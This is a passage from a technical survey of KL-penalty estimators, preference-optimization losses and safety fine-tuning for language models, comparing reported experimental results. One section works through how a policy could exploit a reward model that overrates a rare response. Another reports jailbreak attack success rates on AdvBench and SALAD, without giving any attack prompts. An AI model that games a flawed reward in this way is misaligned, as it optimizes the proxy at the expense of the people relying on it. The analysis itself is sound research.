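The correct gradient is 0.198. For both k1 and k3, the gradients from the two placements add up to this value. But k3 in the reward, used alone, gives a gradient with the wrong sign. It penalizes B far more than A, so training makes B even rarer when it has already become too rare.

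For text, most implementations compute the loss token by token, so each token's gradient omits that token's effect on the KL of later tokens. A token-level k2 loss therefore gives only part of the gradient of the KL between whole responses, while putting k1 in the reward can give all of it.

### Samples from an older policy

Developers often generate a large batch of responses and update the policy several times before generating more. The later updates use samples from an older policy, π_old, so the formulas above no longer hold exactly. PyTorch's documentation for k3 warns that the average estimates neither KL when the samples come from any other source.

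The usual correction multiplies each estimate by π/π_old. The samples now come from a fixed distribution, so differentiating the corrected estimate gives the right gradient. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, apply this to k3 at each token. Working out the derivative gives

∇[(π/π_old) k3] = (π/π_old)(−log r) ∇log π,

which is the gradient of k1 in the reward with the same weight. The lower variance that made k3 attractive as an estimate has no effect on training. The correction also matters for fresh samples, where π/π_old equals 1 but its gradient is not zero.

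According to Liu and colleagues, implementations that use the estimate as a loss usually omit the weight. Including it at each token still ignores the effect on later tokens. A weight for the whole response would account for this effect, but it is a product of hundreds of ratios, so its variance can be very high.

### Experiments with checkable answers

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They used fresh samples and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

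| Estimate and placement | Direction of the expected gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 as a loss | none | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus KL(π_ref ‖ π) | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token | stable |
| k1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | stable, with the best final accuracy |

Variance most likely causes the instability of k1 as a loss. Its expected gradient is zero, so apart from noise, training with it should behave like training without a penalty. The collapse with k3 in the reward is consistent with the wrong sign in the two-response example, but Shah and colleagues also measured high variance for this gradient in a small model of binary sequences.

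The comparison between the two stable methods matters most in practice because GRPO uses k3 as a loss. At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead of using k3 as a loss raised Qwen's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. In another test on Qwen at β = 0.1, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient unbiased, also beat using k3 only as a loss.

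That test keeps the same estimate and corrects its gradient, so it is good evidence that the biased gradient caused the difference. It does not prove that the direction of the KL was the cause, because the correction also accounts for later tokens and changes the strength of the penalty at a given β. In the two-response example, k3's gradient as a loss is twice the correct one. Strength clearly mattered, because accuracy fell as β rose under both methods. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best.

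Comparing methods at the same KL removes the difference in penalty strength. In Tang and Munos's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH at β = 0.001, k3 as a loss reached about the same reward at each KL as the correct gradient. They suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. The best policies under the two penalties differ more when β is small enough to let them move far from the reference. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the intended penalty gives the better response a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. The reversed penalty gives it 71% and 91%, so at β = 0.2 the worse response is 13 times as likely as under the intended penalty.

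To study large divergences, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. Using k3 as the loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL. Accounting for later tokens sped this up, and reducing the gradient's variance sped it up further. Bias and variance therefore both affected training. The experiment puts k3 at some disadvantage because success was measured by KL(π ‖ π_ref), while k3 as a loss minimizes KL(π_ref ‖ π).

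Two papers report better results with k2 as the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* (2025) tested all three estimates on Sudoku, using a language model that does not generate text from left to right. Performance with k1 fluctuated and then collapsed to zero, while k2 reached the highest reward. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) replaced k3 with k2 for answering questions from retrieved documents and reports steadier training and better performance. Neither result shows whether k2 helped by improving the gradient's direction or by reducing its variance, because it does both. For a response that the policy has made 1,000 times less likely, the weight in the gradient is −999 with k3 and −6.9 with k2. DeepSeek-AI blames large weights like k3's for noisy updates and unstable training.

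Training can work despite biased gradients. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with deliberately outdated samples, a setting in which all four combinations give biased gradients. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss stabilized it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the weighted version of k3. This advice is based on earlier studies and adds no independent evidence.

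### Lower variance without a change in bias

Amini and colleagues ran the clearest test of variance. Their estimate uses the same sampled responses as k1, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. This method, called Rao–Blackwellization, keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases the variance. On the film reviews it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

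They then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward, and repeated the training five times with each gradient estimate. With the ordinary estimate, both the reward and the KL varied widely between runs. With the lower-variance estimate, every run reached a high reward at a moderate KL. They also trained 18 models with each estimate at different values of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the lower-variance estimate.

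Both are unbiased estimates of the same KL, so variance must explain the difference. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so the experiment cannot show whether lower variance reduces overoptimization.

### Preference rewards

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B using a reward model trained on human preferences. They put each KL estimate in the reward with β = 0.02 and trained for about 100 steps, adjusting 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. Other language models then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.7% with k1, 47.1% with k2, 49.0% with k3 and 48.2% with no penalty.

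So k3 in the reward, which made Shah and colleagues' models collapse, did slightly better than the correct method. This is probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two parts of k3's gradient almost cancel. If A's probability in the two-response example is 55% instead of 90%, k3 in the reward gives a gradient of −0.0003, compared with a correct gradient of 0.050. Using k3 is then nearly the same as using no penalty, and the win rates for the two were similar. All the differences in win rate are small for a test with 805 instructions.

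The results on mathematics and code are a poor guide to how strong a penalty should be for preference rewards. A program that checks answers stays correct however far the policy moves, so a weak penalty does little harm. DeepSeek-AI also report that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. But a learned reward can be badly wrong about unusual responses. The algebra of the gradients still applies to preference rewards because it does not depend on the source of the reward.

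The direction of the KL could matter much more for a learned reward. Suppose a reward model gives every response a reward of 0, except for one that it mistakenly gives 1 and that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. At β = 0.1, the best policy under KL(π ‖ π_ref) produces this overrated response 2.2% of the time. Under KL(π_ref ‖ π), the direction that k3 enforces when used as a loss, the best policy produces it 90% of the time. The reversed penalty mainly discourages a policy from making common responses much rarer, and puts almost no limit on how much the policy can favor a rare one.

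Training could exploit the rare response only after sampling it, so the calculation describes the objective and not what a typical run would do. A direct test would train some policies with k3 as a loss and others with k1 in the reward, all against the same preference reward model, and compare their scores under a separate gold reward model at the same KL.

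## Training experiments that change the divergence

If the statistics of estimators govern training, they should predict how divergences rank when one is swapped for another, but two of the statistical arguments lead to opposite rankings. Based on variance, JS and TV should do better than KL and reverse KL, whose formulas contain unbounded exponentials. But KL and reverse KL keep growing after JS and TV flatten out, so they should do better based on saturation.

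Both arguments concern the chosen–rejected divergence. Some papers that offer a choice of divergence use the chosen divergence for a different purpose, so their experiments test these predictions only indirectly, though they do show how much a comparison of losses can depend on tuning.

### f-PO and a rerun with matched settings

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, train the policy to match the optimal policy of RLHF under a divergence of the developer's choice. With ordinary pairs, this becomes a comparison of two probabilities. The label says that the chosen response is better with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, while the policy puts that probability at σ(m). The loss is

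(1 − ε) f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−m)/ε).

With f(u) = −log u this becomes DPO as ε goes to zero, and with f(u) = u log u it is EXO, another method from 2024. (Han and colleagues call the first reverse KL and the second KL. Other papers use the names the other way round.)

When annotators disagree, changing f also changes the ideal policy. Suppose they prefer A to B 80% of the time and ε is 0.001. DPO's best margin is 1.38, or odds of 4 to 1, which matches the annotators' 80% preference. EXO's best margin is 4.14, or odds of 63 to 1. For this pair, EXO has the same effect as DPO with β cut to a third.

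Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B using f-PO with six divergences, and GPT-4 judged the results. Their best version used an α-divergence, from a family that interpolates between forward and reverse KL. On Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, it beat the starting model 80.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO. On summaries, f-PO won 84.0% of the time and DPO 57.0%. However, the DPO figures came from an earlier paper, and Han and colleagues chose α by trying several values.

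*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, which introduced Bregman preference optimization (BPO), repeated the HH comparison with the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size for every loss. The advantage of the α-divergence over DPO shrank from 22.5 points to 4. The table shows win rates in percent for some of the losses, and the entropy of the policy's output, a measure of its variety. The starting model's entropy was 3.51.

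| Loss | Version | Wins against chosen responses | Wins against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-DPO | forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.35 |
| f-DPO | JS | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.72 |
| f-PO | JS | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| f-PO | α-divergence | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 |
| f-PO | EXO | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| BPO | KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| BPO | LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
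| BPO | scaled Basu's power | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

f-DPO, from *Beyond Reverse KL*, changes the penalty on the distance between policy and reference. Forward KL did worst of all in that role, but in f-PO the same divergence is simply DPO. The name of a divergence therefore predicts little unless one also knows which two distributions it compares.

Using identical settings also doesn't mean the methods were equally well tuned. Under the forward KL penalty, the margin is β(1/ρ_r − 1/ρ_c), where ρ is again π/π_ref. At β = 0.1, making the rejected response 20 times less likely gives a margin of 1.9, while the same change gives only 0.3 under DPO. The forward KL policy can therefore reach a low loss without moving far from the reference, and its entropy stayed close to the starting model's. A smaller β might have closed much of the gap. EXO's low entropy is also consistent with the calculation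 above, in which EXO behaved like DPO with a smaller β.

The differences in win rate between most of the other losses are within sampling error. All the win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test prompts and a standard error of about three points each.

### Bregman losses with exponential weights

The BPO losses in the table are a cleaner test of estimator statistics, because they all have the same ideal policy as DPO and differ only in how they weight pairs. DPO weights each pair by σ(−m). The scaled Basu's power loss weights it by

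(e^(λm) + e^(−(λ+1)m))/4,

where λ is a tuning parameter. Both weights are ½ at the start of training. At λ = −½ the new weight falls as the margin grows, much as DPO's does. When λ is positive, it eventually rises with the margin. At λ = 1 and a margin of 4, it is 13.6, whereas DPO's is 0.018. A pair misordered by the same amount has a weight of 745.

LSIF is the case λ = 1 without the rescaling, which makes its weights eight times larger still. If every pair has just one label, the loss doesn't stop a margin from growing, and the gradient gets stronger as the margin grows. LSIF did about as well as DPO, although by the variance argument it should be one of the worst losses to train. Perhaps the margins stayed too small for the exponentials to matter. The BPO paper reports that larger values of λ spread the margins more widely and, up to a point, improved both the win rate and the entropy.

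For the summarization test, the researchers used the version of each framework that had the best win rate on HH. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the power loss won 61.0% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries, f-PO won 52.5% and DPO won 47.0%. Against the starting model, the power loss won 71.0%, f-PO 70.5% and DPO 63.0%. These results are better evidence than the HH result because the researchers selected the versions on a different task.

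Gains on larger models were smaller. Both f-PO and BPO build on SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, f-PO raised SimPO's score by 0.6 to 2.2 points in four setups with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. BPO raised it from 53.7% to 55.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Mistral-7B, two quite different changes to the loss both raised SimPO's score from 21.5% to 23.7%.

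A second research group tested BPO as a baseline in *TokenRatio*. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning with Mistral-7B, BPO with the power loss averaged 58.3% and DPO averaged 59.3%. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 65.7% and 66.2%. Each average has a standard error of about half a point, so the two losses performed roughly equally. The group was promoting its own loss but had no stake in whether BPO beat DPO. BPO showed no advantage on these tests, but they don't measure win rates, so they don't refute the earlier results.

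### Matching ratios for tokens and turns

*TokenRatio* introduces TBPO, a loss that keeps the power loss but applies it to single tokens. At each position, TBPO compares the next token of the chosen response with the next token of the rejected response, each conditioned on its own prefix. Because the two prefixes differ, the normalizer Z no longer cancels. One version of TBPO learns a correction with a small extra network. The other derives the correction from the KL between reference and policy at each prefix, estimated with Schulman's k3.

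The two versions estimated the correction differently, one with a trained network and the other with a sampling formula, but their results were almost the same. They averaged 61.0% and 60.7% on Mistral-7B, and 70.4% and 70.5% on Llama-3-8B. They beat BPO by 2.4 to 4.8 points, far more than the difference between BPO and DPO, so moving from responses to tokens mattered more than changing the function applied to the ratio.

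TBPO's gain probably does not come from a better model of preferences. Its derivation multiplies the preference probabilities of individual tokens to get the probability that annotators prefer the whole response. If each of 200 tokens is preferred with 99% probability, the product is only 13%, even though the same response is favored at every token. TBPO's loss also averages over positions and stops at the end of the shorter response, so it handles length differently from BPO's. Training BPO with the same handling of length would show how much this difference contributes to the gain.

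In *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply ratio matching to agents that act over many turns. They give more weight to turns whose tokens have a low average probability under the reference policy, reasoning that the model has more to learn there. They use a KL-type loss throughout, and the ratio for rejected trajectories enters it directly, without an upper limit. They report competitive results on agent benchmarks. Because the divergence stays fixed, the experiment tests the weighting of turns and provides little evidence about the order of divergences.

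### Six divergences between chosen and rejected responses

The most direct test is in Haldar and colleagues' 2026 paper on rankings. Their loss, f-RPO, extends the general preference loss to ranked lists. It draws "chosen" responses mostly from the upper ranks and "rejected" ones mostly from the lower ranks, then estimates the divergence between the two groups.

The training data has 1,675 prompts, each with five responses from instruction-tuned models of different strengths. A reward model ranked the responses, and Haldar and colleagues discarded any prompt where two adjacent responses in the ranking scored less than 0.5 apart. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for one epoch with each of six divergences, using five random seeds and the same β and learning rate throughout.

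To evaluate a policy, they ranked five responses to each of 369 test prompts by average log-probability per token, then compared this ranking with the reward model's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The starting model scored 0.031. In the table, r is the implicit reward and R the density ratio. The last column divides the standard deviation between seeds by the improvement over the starting model.

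| Divergence | Loss for chosen | Loss for rejected | Ideal r | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^(−r) | r | log R | 0.165 | 7% |
| TV | −½σ(r) | ½σ(r) | depends only on whether R > 1 | 0.149 | 3% |
| Pearson's chi-squared | −r | r²/4 + r | 2(R − 1) | 0.105 | 4% |
| JS | −log σ(r) | −log σ(−r) | log R | 0.104 | 3% |
| Squared Hellinger | e^(−r) | e^r | ½ log R | 0.094 | 2% |
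| KL | −r | e^(r−1) | 1 + log R | 0.093 | 7% |

Reverse KL and KL, the first and the last, both have an unbounded exponential term. For reverse KL, this term is an average of e^(−r) over chosen responses. With the ideal r, its variance for one sample is at least e^KL(Q‖P) − 1, by Song and Ermon's argument with P and Q swapped. If the data consists of two independent responses per prompt, ranked without error, the problem is symmetric in P and Q, so the two exponential terms have the same distribution. With five responses the symmetry is only approximate, but the variance argument still gives no reason to expect such a large gap between them.

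The spread between seeds fits variance theory somewhat better. Relative to the improvement, KL and reverse KL varied about twice as much as JS and TV. But Hellinger varied least, even though it has exponentials on both sides, and a standard deviation from five runs is only a rough estimate. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the relative spread was 8% for reverse KL and 11% for PL-DPO, which extends DPO to rankings and has bounded weights. Reverse KL still did best despite noise of this size.

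KL may have come last because of the link function. The loss is minimized when r = 1 for a response that is equally common among chosen and rejected ones. At β = 0.1, that would make the response 22,026 times as likely as under the reference policy, which cannot hold for typical responses because probabilities must sum to one. The loss also initially raises chosen responses with a weight of 1 but lowers rejected ones with a weight of only 0.37. Using r + 1 instead of r as the critic would fix both problems without changing the divergence, and so would the logarithm in KLDO.

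Using the same β for every divergence also biases the comparison, since Hellinger needs half the β of JS to reach the same policy. The test favors losses that move the policy further at a given learning rate, because it ranks responses by the policy's own probabilities, which still reflect the reference policy's preferences. Tuning β and the learning rate for each divergence could well change the order.

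The paper's standard errors, 0.004 or less, reflect only differences between training runs. With 369 test prompts, the choice of prompts adds an error of about 0.026 to each correlation. Much of that error cancels in comparisons because every loss was tested on the same prompts, so the gap between the top two losses and the rest is probably real, though the order within each group is less certain.

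Haldar and colleagues tested only the top two divergences, reverse KL and TV, on larger models, and which did better depended on the test. Reverse KL ranked responses better on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.154 against 0.129), and the two were about equal on the 7B model (0.483 and 0.486). When a judge compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, TV did better on three of the four models (81% against 70% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example). Both divergences beat PL-DPO on all four.

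### JS and TV in other experiments

Lv and colleagues tested MIO, their JS loss, by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 general prompts with response pairs based on GPT-4's scores. They then evaluated the model on eight sets of mathematics and reasoning problems.

MIO came first on five of the eight test sets and second on two. Its five wins were by 0.02 to 0.14 percentage points. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems whose usual test has 254 questions, its lead is equivalent to less than a tenth of a question. Averaged over all eight sets, MIO scored 25.3%, KTO 25.1% and DPO 23.8%. MIO's lead over DPO is larger on some sets, such as GSM8K's school mathematics problems (40.2% against 36.5%).

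Lv and colleagues list the settings they searched for each baseline but none for MIO, and they give no error bars. One baseline result suggests that tuning had a large effect. With IPO, whose squared loss has no exponential, the model's GSM8K score fell from 32.3% before preference training to 3.7% after it. MIO also drops the pairing that DPO relies on, so the two methods differ in more than the divergence.

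KTO is the TV loss, and DPO is a JS estimate on ordered pairs, so comparing them also bears on the predicted order. The fairest such comparison comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained a range of older methods on the same data to test SimPO and had no reason to favor either KTO or DPO. Han and colleagues reprint the scores. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, DPO beat KTO in all four setups, by 2.0 and 2.3 points on Mistral-7B and by 4.0 and 7.2 on Llama-3-8B. But KTO may have lost because it does not use the pairing.

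The next table sets these results beside the two statistical arguments.

| Divergence | Variance | Saturation | Place in the ranked study | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | grows exponentially with KL(P ‖ Q) | none | sixth | – |
| Reverse KL | grows exponentially with KL(Q ‖ P) | none | first | behind TV in three of four tests of written answers |
| JS | bounded gradients | 92% of its maximum at 99% against 1% | fourth | DPO ahead of KTO on chat; MIO level with KTO on mathematics |
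| TV | bounded loss | 98% of its maximum at 99% against 1% | second | KTO behind DPO on chat, ahead of it on mathematics |

The ranked study put one unbounded and one bounded divergence at the top, which matches neither prediction. TV's second place is also surprising, because its ideal policy does not distinguish among good responses. This is probably because training stopped long before the ideal policy mattered, as one epoch was only about 105 updates. While r is close to zero, σ(r) is nearly linear, so the TV loss pushes each response up or down in proportion to P − Q, the difference between how often it is chosen and how often it is rejected. When both candidates are drawn from the same distribution, this push rises steadily with response quality, so early training preserves the full ranking.

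All six losses except KL start with this same push, differing only in its overall size. The other differences in the table therefore arose later in training, as the implicit rewards moved away from zero. Much longer runs could change the order, because TV could stop distinguishing among good responses and the exponential terms of KL and reverse KL could become large. Haldar and colleagues tested four of the six divergences only on the half-billion-parameter model, so the full order is unknown even for models of a few billion parameters.

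## Evidence from safety fine-tuning on data needs

The fifth prediction was that safety pairs quickly teach a model which response is better, but not by how much. A typical safety pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer, so P and Q are far apart. Such pairs should be very hard to learn from if training needs an accurate density ratio, but easy if it only needs to tell the two kinds of response apart. DPO should also do worse on them than losses based on KL, according to the saturation argument.

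### Compliance–refusal data

Haldar and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas with what they call compliance–refusal data. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies; for a safe prompt, the roles are reversed. Since refusals are right for some prompts and wrong for others, a policy can lower the loss only by distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones. Ordinary preference data requires this less, because both responses to a safe prompt usually answer it.

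Haldar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy implicitly classifies prompts as safe or harmful. They also prove that it gives the correct label at least as much probability with compliance–refusal data as with preference data.

To look for this classification inside a model, they measure the Bhattacharyya distance between its hidden representations of safe and harmful prompts. This distance is D = −log ∫√(pq), where p and q are the distributions of the two sets of representations. It compares prompts, so it differs from both the chosen–rejected and the policy–reference divergence. If safe and harmful prompts are equally common, the best classifier is wrong at most ½e^(−D) of the time.

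The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack success rate is the share of a benchmark's prompts that got a harmful response.

| Loss | Distance | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD | ToxiGen accuracy | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% | 45.91% | 5.59 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% | 53.48% | 41.83 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% | 53.83% | 76.01 |
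| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% | 56.97% | 92.04 |

The overall scores exaggerate small differences because they are relative. They match an average over four benchmarks (three of them in the table), with the worst of the four losses scored 0 on each benchmark and the best scored 100. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the attack rates correspond to 24 successful attacks against DPO, five against KTO, three against BCO and one against KLDO. BCO beat KLDO on SALAD. None of the four did much better than guessing on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is hateful.

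DPO was clearly the weakest, with an average rank of 3.8 over five models, compared with 1.4 for KLDO and 1.6 for BCO. Unless there were ties, KLDO and BCO took the top two places on every model, with KLDO first on three and BCO on two. Their close ranks indicate that saturation made little difference between them, even though KLDO uses KL, which has no upper limit, and BCO uses JS, which does. DPO's result fits its earlier saturation, but it could also be due to DPO comparing pairs, which the other methods don't do. KLDO did not make the models less helpful on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

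When Haldar and colleagues trained on ordinary preference data instead, the distance fell from 9.19 to 3.34 on Qwen and from 5.75 to 4.53 on Llama 3.2. Overall robustness fell from 92 to 61 on Qwen and from 95 to 31 on Llama. The robustness scores are comparable only if both datasets' results were scaled against the same set of losses, but the direction is the same for both models.

### Distance and robustness

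Across models and losses, the distance correlated at −0.82 with attack success on SALAD and at 0.70 with overall robustness. Haldar and colleagues take this as support for earlier safety research that informally linked distance and robustness. But several of the data points come from the same model, and a loss that changes a model more could raise both the distance and the refusal rate without one causing the other.

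Classification accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. Haldar and colleagues (2026) report a distance of 2.48 for Qwen2.5-7B before alignment. If that estimate is accurate, a classifier could already separate safe from harmful prompts with an error rate of at most 4.2%. At a distance of 8, the maximum is 0.02%, so increasing the distance further can hardly improve the classification of familiar prompts. It might still help with unfamiliar prompts, which could fall closer to the boundary.

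The next table shows a larger comparison from the same paper on the compliance–refusal data, for losses that use only preference data. The first columns are for the 7B model, and utility is the average over three tests of knowledge, instruction following and reasoning. These attacks used AdvBench prompts with adversarially optimized additions, so the rates are higher than in the 2025 paper.

| Loss | Distance | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD | Utility | Robustness of the 1.5B model |
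|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8 | 37.2% | 78.9% | 47.9 | 27.6 |
| KTO | 6.0 | 21.3% | 68.4% | 48.6 | 37.3 |
| BCO | 8.5 | 14.3% | 45.0% | 48.2 | 55.9 |
| General loss, KL | 8.3 | 22.1% | 56.5% | 48.8 | 47.3 |
| General loss, JS | 9.1 | 16.7% | 54.0% | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| General loss, squared Hellinger | 10.9 | 11.5% | 38.7% | 48.5 | 74.8 |
| General loss, TV | 13.5 | 11.6% | 39.0% | 47.7 | 57.4 |
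| General loss, reverse KL | 14.3 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 47.1 | 80.0 |
| General loss, Pearson's chi-squared | 17.3 | 0.0% | 16.2% | 48.2 | 60.9 |

(The distance makes up a quarter of the robustness score in the last column, so that score cannot show whether distance predicts robustness.)

Among these nine losses, the correlation between distance and attack success on SALAD is −0.92. This pattern does not hold when reinforcement learning is included. f-GRPO with chi-squared reached a distance of 6.3, about the same as DPO's, but SALAD attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 79% for DPO. A large distance is therefore not necessary for a low attack success rate.

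The ranking doesn't follow the divergences very well. KTO and the general TV loss both estimate total variation, yet their attack rates on SALAD are 68% and 39%. KL, which the 2025 paper recommended for safety because it never saturates, came last among the six general losses at both model sizes. That version of KL has the badly centered link function described in the previous section, so its result is not a fair test of KLDO.

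How strongly each loss pushes down rejected responses may matter more. Under reverse KL, this push never weakens, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Under the other five losses, it shrinks as the response becomes less likely, and under KL it is also weak from the start. Reverse KL had the lowest attack rate on SALAD, and KL had the highest of the six. This explanation is only a guess from the formulas, and comparing the losses with a separately tuned learning rate for each could rule it out.

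### Why wider separation can help

These results seem to conflict with the limits on estimation. The more P and Q differ, the more samples it takes to estimate their divergence or ratio, yet training on more contrasting data produced safer models.

The conflict mostly disappears if safety requires a correct classification instead of an accurate ratio. The two tasks scale differently. Classification needs less data when the classes are more widely separated, as a classical theorem about the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, shows. Suppose all examples lie within a distance ρ of the origin, and some boundary through the origin separates the two classes with every example at least γ away from it. The perceptron then makes at most (ρ/γ)² mistakes, however many examples it sees. This limit is 100 mistakes when γ is a tenth of ρ, and four when γ is half of ρ.

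The Fisher-information calculation for lopsided labels also showed that the ranking is easy to learn but the margin is hard to measure. For a clearly harmful request, refusing at odds of a thousand to one when the correct odds are a million to one does little harm. The exact odds matter more for requests near the boundary, where the model has to extrapolate.

The theorem assumes that the features that separate the classes are also the right ones. Compliance–refusal data helps satisfy this assumption, because neither a refusal phrase nor a helpful tone identifies the chosen response without the prompt.

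### SafeDPO and BSO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, avoid estimating the ratio between safe and unsafe responses. They start from an objective that forbids unsafe responses altogether, so the ideal policy gives them zero probability and the ideal margin of a safe response over an unsafe one is infinite. No finite dataset could reveal an infinite margin. The developer imposes it instead, using a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe:

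- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If only the less helpful response is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The method then runs ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, it can also subtract a constant Δ from the margin, which makes training push the two responses further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the optimal policy, which makes sense because an infinite margin stays infinite after subtracting a finite number.

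The training data was PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. A separate cost model rated about 97% of the 7B model's responses harmless. With the same settings, the harmless share was between 95.5% and 97.9% for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The swaps accounted for most of the safety gain, since the harmless share was already high at Δ = 0 and changed little up to Δ = 20. Simply removing pairs with an unsafe chosen response was much less effective.

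Human annotators rated SafeDPO safer than the model before preference training (0.943 against 0.43) but less helpful (0.499 against 0.868). The automated judges disagreed with them about helpfulness, possibly because the judges counted safety as part of it.

*BSO* derives a similar method by matching density ratios. It subtracts a penalty C from the reward of unsafe responses. Under the ideal policy, the odds of one response over another are then the reference odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the annotators' helpfulness odds. If only the first response is unsafe, they are also multiplied by e^(−C/β). Matching these odds with the logistic Bregman loss gives SafeDPO's loss, with C in the role of Δ.

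This target is finite for finite C, but the practical algorithm loses this property. Since a large C is numerically unstable, *BSO* combines a moderate C with SafeDPO's swaps and deletions. After the swaps, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin between the safe and unsafe responses grows. The final margin depends on when training stops, and the theorem about recovering the ideal ratio no longer applies.

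*BSO* reports better harmlessness and helpfulness than SafeDPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, again with about 27,000 pairs. By default, it uses the scaled Basu's power loss with a small λ. On Qwen, performance was best at C = 30 and λ = 0.2, but both harmlessness and helpfulness collapsed at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.

The size of the weights explains why training is so sensitive to λ. At the start of training, a mixed pair has an adjusted margin of −C, and the power loss gives it a weight of about e^((λ+1)C)/4. This weight is about 10^15 at the best setting and about 10^25 at λ = 1, compared with ½ for a pair whose responses are equally safe. Training can work with weights this large only if the optimizer or gradient clipping rescales them. SafeDPO's weights never exceed 1, and it worked across a wide range of Δ. This supports the fourth prediction, about losses with unbounded exponential terms,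 although oversized gradients would explain the collapse even if estimator variance played no part.

### DPO's weakness at teaching refusals

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues from DPO's gradient that its loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. One way this can happen is that DPO almost stops training on a pair before the refusal becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and a 200-token harmful answer becomes less likely by 0.2 nats per token, while the refusal's probability stays the same. The harmful answer's log-probability falls by 40 nats, which raises the margin to 4 and cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.018.

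The model has then learned to avoid one harmful answer but not to refuse, so it may give a different harmful answer. Likelihood displacement can make this worse, as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues therefore split the objective in two. One part trains refusals, including refusals after an unsafe answer has begun, and the other makes the model unlearn harmful knowledge. Each part can continue after the other has succeeded. This criticism centers on how the gradient saturates as a single pair's margin grows, which more pairs of the same kind would not fix.

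### The source of the examples

Separation can also come from features unrelated to safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of prompts at 10,000 and varied where the responses came from. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first had supervised training on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then three epochs of DPO.

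GPT-4o judged the responses to 100 AdvBench prompts. A second measure counted responses that contained no standard refusal phrase. The table reports each measure's average over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who or what decided | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-preferred, from the dataset | the model's own | the source | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's | the model's own | the source | 54% | 77% |
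| a larger open model's | the model's own | the source | 55% | 85% |
| best of six similar-sized models | worst of the same pool | a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| best of eleven models | worst of the same pool | a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| from the dataset | from the dataset | human annotators | 26% | 74% |
| the model's own best | the model's own worst | a reward model | 14% | 54% |

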